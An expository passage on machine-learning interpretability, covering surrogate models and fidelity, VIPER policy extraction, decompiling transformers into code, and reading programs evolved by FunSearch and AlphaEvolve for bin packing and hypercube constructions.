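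The list may also be incomplete. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) notes that restricting the depth of the trees and the features they use makes the task manageable but can hide good models. Earlier methods also usually had to turn a continuous feature such as income into a few coarse yes-or-no tests before the search began. *ArborEnum* (2026) can list the exact set without this step on many datasets, and uses approximations on harder ones. Heile and colleagues' program, PRAXIS, gives up a general guarantee of completeness to run much faster, and recovered almost the whole set in most of their tests. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) produces trees in order from the best score downwards, so a user can stop after any number of them.

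Even with a complete list, choosing a tree that fits a belief gives no new evidence for that belief. The data on the 1,000 borrowers support the late-payment tree slightly better than the debt tree, whatever the lender thinks about debt. An expert's belief may also be wrong, such as the belief that glucose is low in meningitis because bacteria eat it.

The set also may not contain the model an expert needs. A tree that gave pneumonia patients with asthma the risk they would face without intensive care would predict the 1990s hospital records less accurately, so it might not score well enough to be in the set. A doctor could choose a tree that ignores asthma, but would still have to use medical knowledge to account for the danger asthma poses.

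## Readable copies of opaque systems

Researchers also fit trees and programs to the outputs of another system, usually a neural network that nobody can read. They train the copy, called a *surrogate*, on inputs paired with the network's answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. A person who reads the surrogate learns exactly how it works, but learns about the network only to the extent that the two agree.

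### Measuring agreement

*Fidelity* is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which a copy agrees with the system it copies. For a network f, a copy g and a distribution D,

fidelity = P(g(x) = f(x)), where x is drawn from D.

Suppose a bank uses a network to assess loans, and an analyst fits a tree to its decisions on 1,000 applicants:

| Applicants | Number | Tree agrees with network | Fidelity |
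|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 940 | 98.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The tree has 95% fidelity, yet it gets the network's decision wrong for four out of five self-employed applicants. Fidelity also depends on who applies, so at a branch where half the applicants are self-employed, the same tree's fidelity would be about 59%.

Gaps between groups also occur in real data. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports that on a hospital dataset, one measure of a small tree's fidelity to the model it copied differed by 8.1 percentage points between men and women. That model's accuracy differed by only 3.6 points. Training the copied models to be fairer narrowed most such gaps but did not close them.

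A copy can match the original's outputs but reach them in a different way. The late-payment tree and the debt tree from the last chapter agree on 900 of the 1,000 invented borrowers. If a lender secretly used the first, the second would be a copy with 90% fidelity, although the two trees have no test in common. Two models in the same Rashomon set can therefore be good copies of each other and still imply different reasons for the same decision.

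Rudin describes a more harmful case, in which a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history without using race. Because race is correlated with both, a fairly accurate copy could contain the rule that the model predicts arrest for black people. She thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations. She suggests calling such copies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

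### How VIPER copies a network

Copying is harder when a system makes a series of decisions, because each decision affects which inputs come next. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that copies a network's *policy*, the rule for choosing an agent's action from what the agent observes. In the video game Pong, for example, the policy moves a paddle up or down based on the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle.

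VIPER also needs an estimate of Q(s, a), the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the network afterwards. V(s) is the total if the agent follows the network from the start. The method has five steps:

1. Play some games and record the states that occur. The network plays in the first round, and the latest tree plays in every later round.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
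3. Weight each state by V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), the reward that the worst possible action would lose.
4. Draw a sample in which states with higher weights appear more often, and fit a decision tree to it.
5. Repeat, then keep the tree that performs best in testing.

The tree has to play in step 1 because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never reach. If the examples came only from the network's games, the tree would have nothing to imitate in those states.

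The weights in step 3 focus the tree's training on states where the choice of move has a large effect on the score. Suppose the network predicts a final score of 20 points. While the ball is far away, the worst move might reduce that only to 19.9, so the state's weight is the difference, 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move might reduce it to 19, so the weight is 1. The second state is ten times as likely to be drawn.

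Bastani and colleagues prove that judging copies by how often they agree with the network can favour the worse copy. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The network moves it left, then down near the end, to collect a large reward. A copy that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the turning, so it gets nothing. A copy that always goes right disagrees with the network almost everywhere but collects a reward nearly as large at the other end. The first copy has much higher fidelity, although the second is much better at the task.

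On Pong, VIPER ran 80 rounds of ten games and produced a decision tree with 769 nodes that won every point in testing, as did the network it copied. An earlier method that only counted how often the tree agreed with the network needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned slightly less reward than the network.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could check, and trees of this size are easier for a computer to check than for a person to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can extract the rules behind one of VIPER's actions, but that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. A computer took under three seconds to find how far a Pong state could change before the tree chose a different action. A tool for neural networks took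 between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four such states, and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

### Replacing the network or explaining it

An experiment with a simplified version of Pong shows why it matters whether the tree or the network is in use. The opponent was a wall, and the player lost if the ball got past the paddle. Both the network and a 31-node tree copied from it played perfectly in testing. Bastani and colleagues then used a solver to check the tree's closed-loop behaviour, meaning how its moves and the ball's motion affect each other over time. They found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it.

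The researchers added one test to the tree to correct its action in that situation, and the solver proved that the new tree never loses. If the tree controls the paddle, this proof covers the system in use even if the tree no longer agrees with the network, as long as the assumptions about the ball's motion hold.

If the network stays in control, the proof does not apply to it. The network did not have the copy's fault, since it handled that starting position correctly, but Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether it failed from some other position. Reading the copy therefore could not establish that the network was free of faults.

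*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) separates policies that are readable by design from surrogates, and counts VIPER's trees as surrogates. This classification describes how a policy was produced, but a reader also needs to know which policy is running to tell what the text guarantees.

### Whether an approximate copy can explain

Rudin's objection to explaining a black box with a second model applies when the black box stays in use. She argues that even if the second model has 90% fidelity, people can't trust its explanations without knowing which tenth are wrong, so they can't trust the black box either.

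Science depends on approximate models, but that is a convincing defence of a copy only when someone has found out where the copy goes wrong. Newton's laws of motion are slightly wrong, yet engineers use them to send spacecraft to other planets, and physicists know when the errors become large, such as near the speed of light. The self-employed applicant can't tell from a fidelity of 95% that the copy fails mostly on people like her.

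People who can run the network can check whether it agrees with the copy on the case at hand. They can also test a claimed reason by changing one input, such as the applicant's debt, and running the network again. This test would expose the false rule about race, since changing only a defendant's race would leave the original model's output unchanged. The applicants and defendants affected by the decisions usually can't run such tests, so Rudin's objection is strongest for them.

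Her remedy is to use a readable model in the first place. Researchers who want to explain how people behave don't have that option, because they can't replace the people with a rule list. They have to fit models to behaviour and treat those models as hypotheses.

### Programs fitted to people and language models

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) did this for repeated rock-paper-scissors. They used records of 411 people who each played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 computer opponents with exploitable habits. Four language models then played the same opponents: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT 5.1 and the smaller GPT OSS 120B.

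For each set of games, AlphaEvolve searched for Python programs that predict the player's next move. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose programs and an automatic score to select among them. Programs scored higher if they made accurate predictions on games held back from fitting and if their code was simpler. The researchers estimated simplicity from the number of operations and variables in the code.

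The researchers compared the best programs with three alternatives on new games. The programs predicted moves much better than assuming that players choose at random, and better than an established type of model from behavioural economics. They roughly matched a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, in predicting people and GPT OSS 120B, and did better than it for the other three models. The researchers suspect that the neural network had fitted chance patterns in its training data.

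Programs that predicted the behaviour better than a neural network still left much of it unpredicted. The program that the researchers chose to study for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.333 and perfect prediction scores 1.

For each player, many programs predicted almost equally well but differed greatly in complexity. The researchers therefore studied the simplest program whose score was within 0.005 of the best, citing Occam's razor. A simpler program is easier to read and leaves out parts that add little to the predictions. But it isn't more likely to match what happens inside the player, because people and language models don't necessarily work in the simplest way that fits their behaviour.

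All the chosen programs learn which moves work well and try to predict the opponent. The program for people only tracks how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models track which move tends to follow which, and the one for GPT 5.1 looks back two moves. These three language models won more often than people did, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because they model the opponent in more detail.

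They call the programs hypotheses that the predictions support, and say they do not claim that these are true accounts of how players decide. They propose looking inside the language models for matching computations. This caution is justified. They checked that most of the well-fitting programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the opponent in some way, but that check did not cover how much of the opponent's history the programs track, and their explanation of the win rates depends on this. The program for people also describes an average over hundreds of players, so it may not describe any one of them.

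### Turning networks into code

Researchers can look inside a neural network more easily than inside a person, and some try to extract a program from its workings instead of fitting one to its outputs. The method in *Opening the AI black box* (2024) trains a recurrent network on a task, simplifies it and finds the separate states it moves between. It then converts the rules for moving between those states into Python.

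Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to convert because they mix many pieces of information in the same numbers. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoid this by designing a transformer for conversion. Training pushes each part towards either fetching one value from the input or doing simple arithmetic, usually on two values. A program then finds a formula for each part and assembles the formulas into code. On the tasks that both can handle, the results are comparable to those of the earlier method for recurrent networks. But their method does not apply to transformers already trained in the ordinary way.

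In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate the whole of a small, standard transformer into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. They then remove every part that makes little difference to the output and replace the remaining tables of numbers with simpler ones where they can. They count the result as a success if it gives the same answer as the original transformer on at least 90% of inputs.

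One network had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Its full translation had 16,201,616 lines, which the method cut to three. The short program calculates each character's share of the string and gives the highest score to the character with the largest share.

The method worked only on networks that could handle inputs longer than those they were trained on, perhaps because the others had learned a patchwork of shortcuts that no short program describes. It succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network could handle longer inputs, and for nine of 14 artificial languages.

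These programs are better evidence about a network's workings than a tree fitted to its outputs, because each line comes from a part of the network. But they can disagree with the network on up to a tenth of inputs, and some lines are hard to read. In a program for sorting numbers, one line applies a function that the researchers could not replace with a simple operation, so they inferred what it does from sample inputs. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

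Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried to convert such parts, in models that are small by current standards. A transformer contains many *attention heads*, each of which sets how much the model draws on every earlier word as it processes the current one. The researchers showed a language model examples of a head's weights and asked it to write Python code that reproduces them from the text alone. They scored each program by its overlap with the head:

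overlap = (sum of the smaller weights) / (sum of the larger weights).

For example, a head might put 0.8 of its weight on the first word and 0.2 on the previous word, while the program puts all its weight on the first word. The overlap is then 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%.

With the best program for each head, overlap averaged 79% for Llama-3B. For GPT-2, the paper gives 69% in its main text and 61% in an appendix. When the researchers replaced the best-matched quarter of the heads with programs, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) rose by as little as 16%. Replacing 30–40% of the heads did not significantly reduce scores on six question-answering tests.

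Hayes and colleagues conclude that their programs almost completely capture what those heads do, but their own comparison with deleting the heads casts doubt on this. On the question-answering tests, deleting the same heads did about as little harm as replacing them with programs, up to roughly half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Many of those heads attend mostly to the first word and may contribute little. In Llama-3B, programs preserved next-word prediction better than deletion at every level of replacement tested, which is stronger evidence that they capture something the model uses.

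For more than 95% of the heads in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best-matching program was one the language model had written for a different head. A good match may therefore reflect a pattern common to many heads more than the workings of that particular head. The programs also reproduce only which words a head attends to. The network's weights still determine what information the head takes from those words and what the model does with it.

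## Programs evolved by language models

Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to write programs that imitate players of a game. More often, researchers use such systems to find a program that solves a problem, and then run that program itself. Fidelity is not an issue here, because the code people read is the whole procedure. It can still be hard to tell what the program does in general and why it beats earlier methods, and even the people who ran the search may be unable to explain it.

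### How the search works

FunSearch, from the AI company Google DeepMind, drew wide attention to this approach. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe it. The user supplies a function that scores any candidate solution, and usually a skeleton program with one part left open. To pack items into bins, for example, the skeleton puts each item in the bin with the highest priority, and FunSearch looks for a good way to set the priorities. It repeats five steps:

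1. Pick two programs from a database, favouring high scores and short text.
2. Put both in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the heading of a new function with no content.
3. Have a language model write the new function.
4. Run the result on a set of test problems, and discard it if it takes too long or gives invalid answers.
5. Otherwise, add it to the database with its score.

FunSearch divides its database into separate groups called islands. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with a top program from one of the others. This helps stop the whole search from settling on variants of one mediocre idea. The experiments used about a million programs from the language model.

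AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, follows the same basic loop. *ResearchEVO* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve can evolve entire codebases instead of a single function. The paper adds that all these systems stop once they have good code, leaving people to explain it. Its own system has a language model write a research paper about the winning program, but only after the search has ended, so programs still survive because of their scores, whether or not anyone understands them.

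Even people who read code well can struggle to follow such a search. For *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight engineers and researchers as they explored a search that had produced 50 programs. The participants consistently reported that they could not tell each program's strategy from the code and scores. Two of them found short written descriptions of the changes the most helpful information on the screen.

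### What FunSearch's developers claimed

Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable, by which they mean "clearly easier to read and understand compared to a list of numbers". The comparison suits the mathematical problems in their paper. One concerns *cap sets*, collections of equally long strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three strings lie on a line. Mathematicians build large cap sets from small ones using *admissible sets*, which are also collections of strings. FunSearch found an admissible set with 237,984 strings, but the program that generates it is only a few lines long.

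Reading a program also led to a better result. One program, for strings of length 12, treated the positions in four groups of three. The researchers checked the admissible set it produced and found that rotating the entries within any group left the set unchanged. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which let them handle much longer strings.

The size of the largest cap set grows roughly like Cⁿ, where n is the length of the strings, and nobody knows the exact value of C. The first program raised the best lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the search for symmetric sets raised it to 2.2202. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, fewer than 1% of the full-size sets for length 12 have the symmetry, so people had little reason to expect the symmetry.

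The claim that evolved programs are easier to understand is weaker for bin packing, because the alternative there is another short rule, not a list of 237,984 strings. An evolved program may be easier to understand than such a list and still be much harder to understand than the rule it replaces.

### What c12 does

In *online bin packing*, items arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each in a bin before it sees the next. All the bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible. A standard method, BestFit, works like the bin program in the first chapter and puts each item in the partly filled bin where it leaves the least room. It opens a new bin only if the item fits in none of these.

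FunSearch found programs that used fewer bins than BestFit on its test data. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tried to work out what these programs do and why they succeed. The easiest to read, which they call c12, is for bins with a capacity of 150 and items whose sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. It scores each bin by its leftover, the space that would remain after adding the item:

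| Leftover | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

The item goes in the bin with the highest score, or in the first of them if there is a tie.

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when two bins have 45 and 55 units free and a third, empty bin has 150. The leftovers would be 5, 15 and 110, which score 2, 0.97 and 0.99, so c12 puts the item in the first bin, as BestFit would. Without the first bin, BestFit would use the one with 55 units free, but c12 would open the empty bin because 0.99 is higher than 0.97.

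The table is enough to work out what c12 does in general. An empty bin always scores 0.99, since even the largest item leaves 50 units free in it. A bin with a leftover of 8 to 21 can never beat that score. The program therefore follows a rule with two thresholds:

- If the item would leave 7 units or less in some bin, use the tightest of these bins.
- Otherwise, use the first bin in which it would leave 22 units or more.

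The differences between scores from 0.9 to 0.98 never affect the choice. Herrmann and Pallez note that deleting ten lines of the program would not change its behaviour.

The rule differs from c12 only where c12 treats slightly different fits alike, such as leftovers of 4 and 5. Herrmann and Pallez compared the rule with c12 on 1,000 sets of 500 items. The rule and c12 used the same number of bins on 68.8% of the sets and never differed by more than one bin. Both used about 2% fewer bins than BestFit on average.

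Reading c12 shows what it does, but not why it beats BestFit. Herrmann and Pallez's explanation depends on the sizes of the items. Putting the item of size 40 in the bin with 55 units free would waste the remaining 15 units, because no item is smaller than 20. c12 instead leaves that bin open for an item of 48 to 55, which would nearly fill it. About one item in ten is in that range.

Saving space in this way helps only if enough items are still to come. In Herrmann and Pallez's tests, BestFit did better than c12 on average when there were fewer than 90 items. Neither the smallest item size nor the number of items appears in c12's code, so a reader has to learn both elsewhere to see why the program works.

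### Where reading c14 stops helping

The program that Herrmann and Pallez call c14 is for bins with a capacity of 100. Its items follow a Weibull distribution, a hump-shaped curve that here puts about 80% of the sizes between 21 and 59. It has only three lines of calculation. For an item of size s, the first line gives each bin the score

f(b) = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³,

where b is the bin's free space and c is the largest free space in any bin, which is normally 100 because an empty bin is available. For an item of size 40, bins with 50, 80 and 100 units free score 64.1, 14.1 and 6.4. In practice, fuller bins nearly always score higher.

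The second line reverses the sign of every score except the score of any bin the item would fill exactly. The three bins now score −64.1, −14.1 and −6.4. If the program ended here, it would be easy to describe. It would put the item in a bin it fills exactly, if there were one, and otherwise open an empty bin.

The last line is `score[1:] -= score[:-1]`, which subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. The result depends on the order of the bins:

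| Free space, in order | Final scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 80, 100 | −64.1, 50.0, 7.7 | the bin with 80 free |
| 80, 50, 100 | −14.1, −50.0, 57.7 | the empty bin |

Putting the same three bins in a different order changes the program's choice. Herrmann and Pallez regard this line as the point where reading the code is no longer enough to understand the program. A person can still calculate any single choice, as in the table, but each bin's score depends on its neighbour, whose free space depends on everything the program has packed so far. This makes it very hard to tell from the code what the program usually does.

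Herrmann and Pallez noticed that the last line favours bins that are nearly empty or that come after a fairly full bin. They therefore compared c14 with WorstFit, which puts each item in the partly filled bin with the most room. They packed 50,000 items with c14 and recorded what WorstFit would have done with each one. When neither method opened a new bin, the two usually chose the same bin. However, c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit would have used a partly filled one.

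The researchers then checked how much room the item would have left in the bin that WorstFit preferred. In most of these cases, it was less than about 20 units. From this they inferred a rule:

1. If the item fits some bin exactly, use that bin.
2. Otherwise, if it would leave more than about 20 units in some partly filled bin, use the one with the most room.
3. Otherwise, open a new bin.

The number 20 does not appear in c14's code. The rule is also only approximate. It would put the item of size 40 in the bin with 80 units free for both orders in the table, but c14 does so for only one. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that the rule differs noticeably from the program's behaviour. They add that they needed several attempts and knowledge of scheduling to find the rule, and that they report only the experiments that succeeded.

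They conclude that a complete black box would have required the same kind of analysis. That is slightly too strong, because reading the last line of the code led them to compare the program with WorstFit. Someone without the code might also have run a misleading test. If there is only one partly filled bin, followed in the list by an empty one, c14 puts an item of size 40 in the empty bin unless the item would exactly fill the other. A tester who varied only the free space in the partly filled bin might therefore conclude that the program never reuses a bin with room to spare, whereas the code shows that the choice also depends on the neighbouring bins.

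Herrmann and Pallez also cite Kim and colleagues' definition, under which a user must be able to predict a method's results. They ask whether a reader could have predicted that the program would beat BestFit, which is much harder than predicting where the program will put an item. BestFit itself might fail this test. Its rule takes one sentence to state, but researchers needed a mathematical analysis to show that it wastes very little space when item sizes are spread evenly between zero and half a bin.

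### A simpler rule with two thresholds

A later system, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), evolves a description in English together with each program. Liu and colleagues, who developed it, used the same five training sets as FunSearch had used for c14. The score in EoH's program depends only on the item's size s and the bin's free space b. Apart from a constant that makes no difference to the choice, it is

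b / ((eᵇ⁻ˢ + 0.7) · eᵇ⁻ˢ) + (s/b) · √(b − s) + (0.5 if b > 4s).

The first part of the formula is large only when the item fits almost exactly. The last part applies only to small items, and one of the program's comments describes it incorrectly. Herrmann and Pallez find the formula less opaque than c14 but still hard to explain.

For an item of size 40, an empty bin scores about 3.10. A bin with a leftover of 0 or 1 scores at least 5.4, and one with a leftover of 27 to 59 scores slightly more than an empty bin. Every other bin scores less than an empty one, so the program opens a new bin instead. The pattern is the same as in c12, but the thresholds are different and change with the size of the item. For an item of size 50, the program reuses a bin only if the leftover is 0 or 1. These thresholds aren't written in the code, so a reader has to calculate them.

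Herrmann and Pallez wrote their own heuristics around the pattern they saw in all three programs. Each has two adjustable thresholds, a and b:

1. If the item would leave no more than a units in some bin, use the tightest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use a bin in which it would leave more than b units, chosen by a standard method such as WorstFit or FirstFit, which takes the first suitable bin.
3. Otherwise, open a new bin.

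These heuristics did at least as well as the evolved programs on the data for which the programs had evolved:

| Items | Thresholds | Fewer bins than BestFit | Fewer bins than the evolved programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| evenly spread from 20 to 100 | a = 5, b = 24 | 2.71% | 0.71% (c12) |
| Weibull | a = 1, b = 21 | 3.39% | 0.12% (c14), 0.15% (EoH) |

The gains over c14 and EoH are tiny. The more useful result is that such a simple rule can match them. Herrmann and Pallez chose the thresholds in minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch needed up to millions of requests to a language model.

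The evolved programs do badly when item sizes follow other distributions, as a benchmark by Sim, Renau and Hart had already shown in detail. With one Weibull distribution of larger items, c14 did so poorly that its results did not fit on Herrmann and Pallez's chart. Their heuristics beat all the evolved programs on every distribution they tested, but the comparison was uneven because they picked new thresholds for each distribution and left the evolved programs unchanged. They accept that their rule is as specialised as the evolved programs once its thresholds are fixed.

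With the simpler rule, people know what to change and when it will fail. For example, if the smallest common item is larger, bins become useless with more space left in them, so raising b is worth trying. The rule does badly when there are few items or when all the items are smaller than b. In the worst case, it can use c/(c − b) times as many bins as necessary, where c is the bin capacity. With a capacity of 150 and b set to 24, that is 19% too many.

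Herrmann and Pallez also question whether FunSearch made a mathematical discovery here. They found no earlier research on online packing with these distributions, so FunSearch improved on general methods that nobody had adapted to them. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, had already argued that FunSearch's contribution to mathematics was not unusually great. But Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing in advance that BestFit could be beaten may have helped them. The evolved programs showed this, although their code did not explain why.

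### The program that found large hypercubes

In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) describes a case in which people managed to explain an evolved program. The question is how large a hypercube a graph of permutations can contain. Permutations are the possible orderings of n numbers, and the graph links two orderings if swapping two numbers turns one into the other. A hypercube extends the square and the cube to any number of dimensions. In d dimensions it has 2ᵈ corners, each linked to d others.

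A small example shows how a hypercube can arise. Take the numbers 0 to 3, and consider only orderings whose first two entries include one of {0, 1} and one of {2, 3}. Four yes-or-no questions then determine the ordering:

- Does the smaller number come first in the first pair?
- Does the smaller number come first in the second pair?
- Does 0 come before 1?
- Does 2 come before 3?

Every combination of answers gives exactly one ordering, so there are 16 orderings. Changing one answer swaps two numbers. The orderings therefore form a four-dimensional hypercube.

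*Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky, Williamson and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for two orderings that could serve as opposite corners of a large hypercube. The team scored each pair with a quantity that is quick to calculate and equals the dimension when the orderings do span a hypercube. The best general construction they had found on their own scored 2n − 4 for even n.

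The first search used FunSearch, cost about $10, and produced programs whose scores also grew like 2n. The second used AlphaEvolve and added up each program's scores for every n from 10 to 50. Its results were only slightly better for several hours, but overnight it found a program whose score grew faster than any fixed multiple of n. This run tested 3,000 to 5,000 programs and would have cost about $70 at public prices.

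Williamson recalls that the program worked but he and his colleagues did not understand why. It took them several days to "decompile" it into something meaningful to humans. Most of the code did nothing useful. It included an optimisation routine that they believe almost never ran, and a search through many possible constructions that always returned the same one.

When n is a power of 2, the part that mattered follows a simple rule. Write each position in binary and reverse the digits. For n = 8, position 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4. Doing this for every position from 0 to 7 gives the ordering

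0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7.

The opposite corner is the same list backwards. For n = 4, the two corners are 0, 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2, 0. The answer to all four questions above is yes for the first corner and no for the second.

Ellenberg and colleagues proved that this construction gives a hypercube for every power of 2, although the search had tested nothing above 50. If n = 2ᵐ, its dimension is

m · 2ᵐ⁻¹ = (n/2) · log₂ n.

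For n = 32 the dimension is 80, compared with a score of 60 for the earlier construction. For n = 1,024 it is 5,120, compared with 2,044. No hypercube in this graph can have more than n · log₂ n dimensions, so the construction always reaches at least half of the maximum.

In the proof, Ellenberg and colleagues draw an ordering as a grid with one mark in each row and column, and divide the grid into rectangular blocks in several overlapping ways. In the orderings that make up the hypercube, each of these m · 2ᵐ⁻¹ blocks contains exactly two marks, which can slope up or down. Each slope is a separate yes-or-no choice, like the four questions for n = 4, so it adds one dimension to the hypercube.

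Herrmann and Pallez call an idea scientifically interesting if it shows why a method works, makes sense without the code, and can guide new methods beyond the original setting. The hypercube construction clearly meets the first two conditions, and it holds far beyond the sizes used in the search. Their account of the bin-packing programs meets much of this standard, but they learned about c14 mostly from experiments.

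### Whether the code added anything to the outputs

Some evidence suggests that the hypercube program's code helped its readers more than its outputs would have. Ellenberg and colleagues had found the pair of orderings for n = 8 before they ran the search, but they noticed the pair's binary pattern only when they had a program that produced such orderings for binary numbers of any length.

However, the program also gave them new outputs. From its scores alone, one could guess that doubling n doubles the score and adds n, which leads to the formula for the dimension. Reversed binary digits are well known in numerical integration, so a specialist might have recognised the pattern from the longer lists for n = 16 or 32. Nobody has tested whether people given only those lists would find the construction.

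The earlier FunSearch runs are a smaller example of what code can add. A program that evolved for n = 11 did badly for n = 13, and another run improved it by changing one number from n/3 to n/4, rounded down. This prompted the researchers to try other values by hand, an idea they would not have got from the outputs alone. Setting the number to 3 gave a score of 2n − 5 for every n.

Several things may have made the hypercube program easier to explain than c14. After the researchers set aside the code that had no effect, an exact rule remained. In c14, every line affects the program's choices, and the best short description of it is approximate. Permutations also allow a proof for every size, while the gain in bin packing depends on which items arrive.

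The search setup may also have helped. The researchers scored each program on 41 values of n and asked in the prompt for a general construction, so a trick that worked for only one size would have added little to a program's score. FunSearch, by contrast, had scored c14 on five sets of items from a single distribution. But testing many sizes does not guarantee a program that people can explain, and Ellenberg and colleagues report that it has given weak results in many FunSearch experiments. It can also eliminate a good idea. Early in the AlphaEvolve run, some programs reversed binary digits, but they scored poorly when n was not a power of 2 and so did not lead to the final program.

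The hypercube program is also an unusually favourable case. Williamson notes that AlphaEvolve does less well on many other problems, and he and his co-authors say the improvements it finds are typically hard to interpret. Their example is a cap set of 512 strings that FunSearch discovered. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had read the program that generated the set and simplified it by hand into an explicit construction, so people know exactly what the set contains. Ellenberg worked on both projects, but he and his colleagues still have no satisfying account of why the set is so large, and they think there may not be one.

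## Names, comments and written explanations of code

Variable names and comments help people read code but do not affect what it does. A computer skips comments and uses a variable's name only to tell that variable apart from the others, so changing `age` to `x7` throughout a program does not change its outputs. Names such as `sqrt` are different, because the programming language or a library ties them to a fixed operation. Readers learn a lot from the variable names a programmer chose, but the program runs the same way even if those names describe the variables incorrectly.

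### A rule list without its names

Replacing the names with arbitrary symbols shows how much they contribute. The arrest list from the first chapter becomes:

1. If p = 1 and q is from 18 to 20, output K.
2. Otherwise, if q is from 21 to 23 and r is 2 or 3, output K.
3. Otherwise, if r is more than 3, output K.
4. Otherwise, output L.

A reader can still work out the output for any values of p, q and r, and trace the rules that led to it. They can find a sufficient reason, such as r = 5, which guarantees K whatever p and q are. They can also prove that p matters only when q is from 18 to 20 and r is 3 or less.

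But the reader can't tell that p is a person's sex, so they have no reason to worry about discrimination. They don't know that K means a predicted arrest. They might guess from the numbers 18 to 23 that q is an age, but q could also be the temperature in a greenhouse.

Without the names, readers can still answer the first three of the six questions in the first chapter, but not the fourth, about what the terms refer to. Even with the names, they couldn't answer the last two from the text alone, but the names let them apply outside knowledge to those questions, as people did with the asthma rule.

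Names can therefore be very useful when they are accurate, but the text doesn't show whether they are. If a clerk had loaded the number of charges into the column for prior offences, the arrest list would look the same.

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that researchers who called the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND were assuming what they were supposed to show. He suggested calling it something like G0034 instead, and seeing whether they could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

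Misleading names can also cancel the usual benefit of names. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to try to understand six methods from real software, with either the original variable names or single letters. For three of the methods, the original names made no significant difference, which the researchers attributed to poor and even misleading names.

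### Whether labels make a model interpretable

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a broader argument about labels. His example is a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram seems easy to understand.

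However, the same mathematics could describe something else. The season might affect room temperature and exercise, which both affect how well someone sleeps, and sleep might affect how much they get done the next day. The calculation doesn't tie any node to sprinklers. If the labels were random strings, the diagram would have the same content but look much harder to interpret.

Wentworth thinks interpretability means connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. In a neural network, researchers might look for a neuron that responds reliably to trees. In a causal or logical model, the equivalent task is to remove the labels and work out what each node stands for. He argues that people are no better at this for one kind of model than for the other. He even sees an advantage in neural networks, because their parts have no labels to give people a false sense of understanding.

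Several people discussing the essay agreed with its main point but thought the title overstated it. One commenter compared models by their number of unlabelled parameters. A probabilistic model with five is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network with 5,000, but if they have a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. The commenter suggested a title like "logic and probability systems can be giant inscrutable messes too".

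Another reply was that structure helps even without labels. If researchers found that a neural network was carrying out a known method of probabilistic inference on a large diagram, that would be major progress, even if they couldn't interpret the diagram's nodes. People who build such a diagram directly know the inference method from the start. A response accepted part of this argument, but noted that the diagram and the network have much the same structure if the inference method is set aside.

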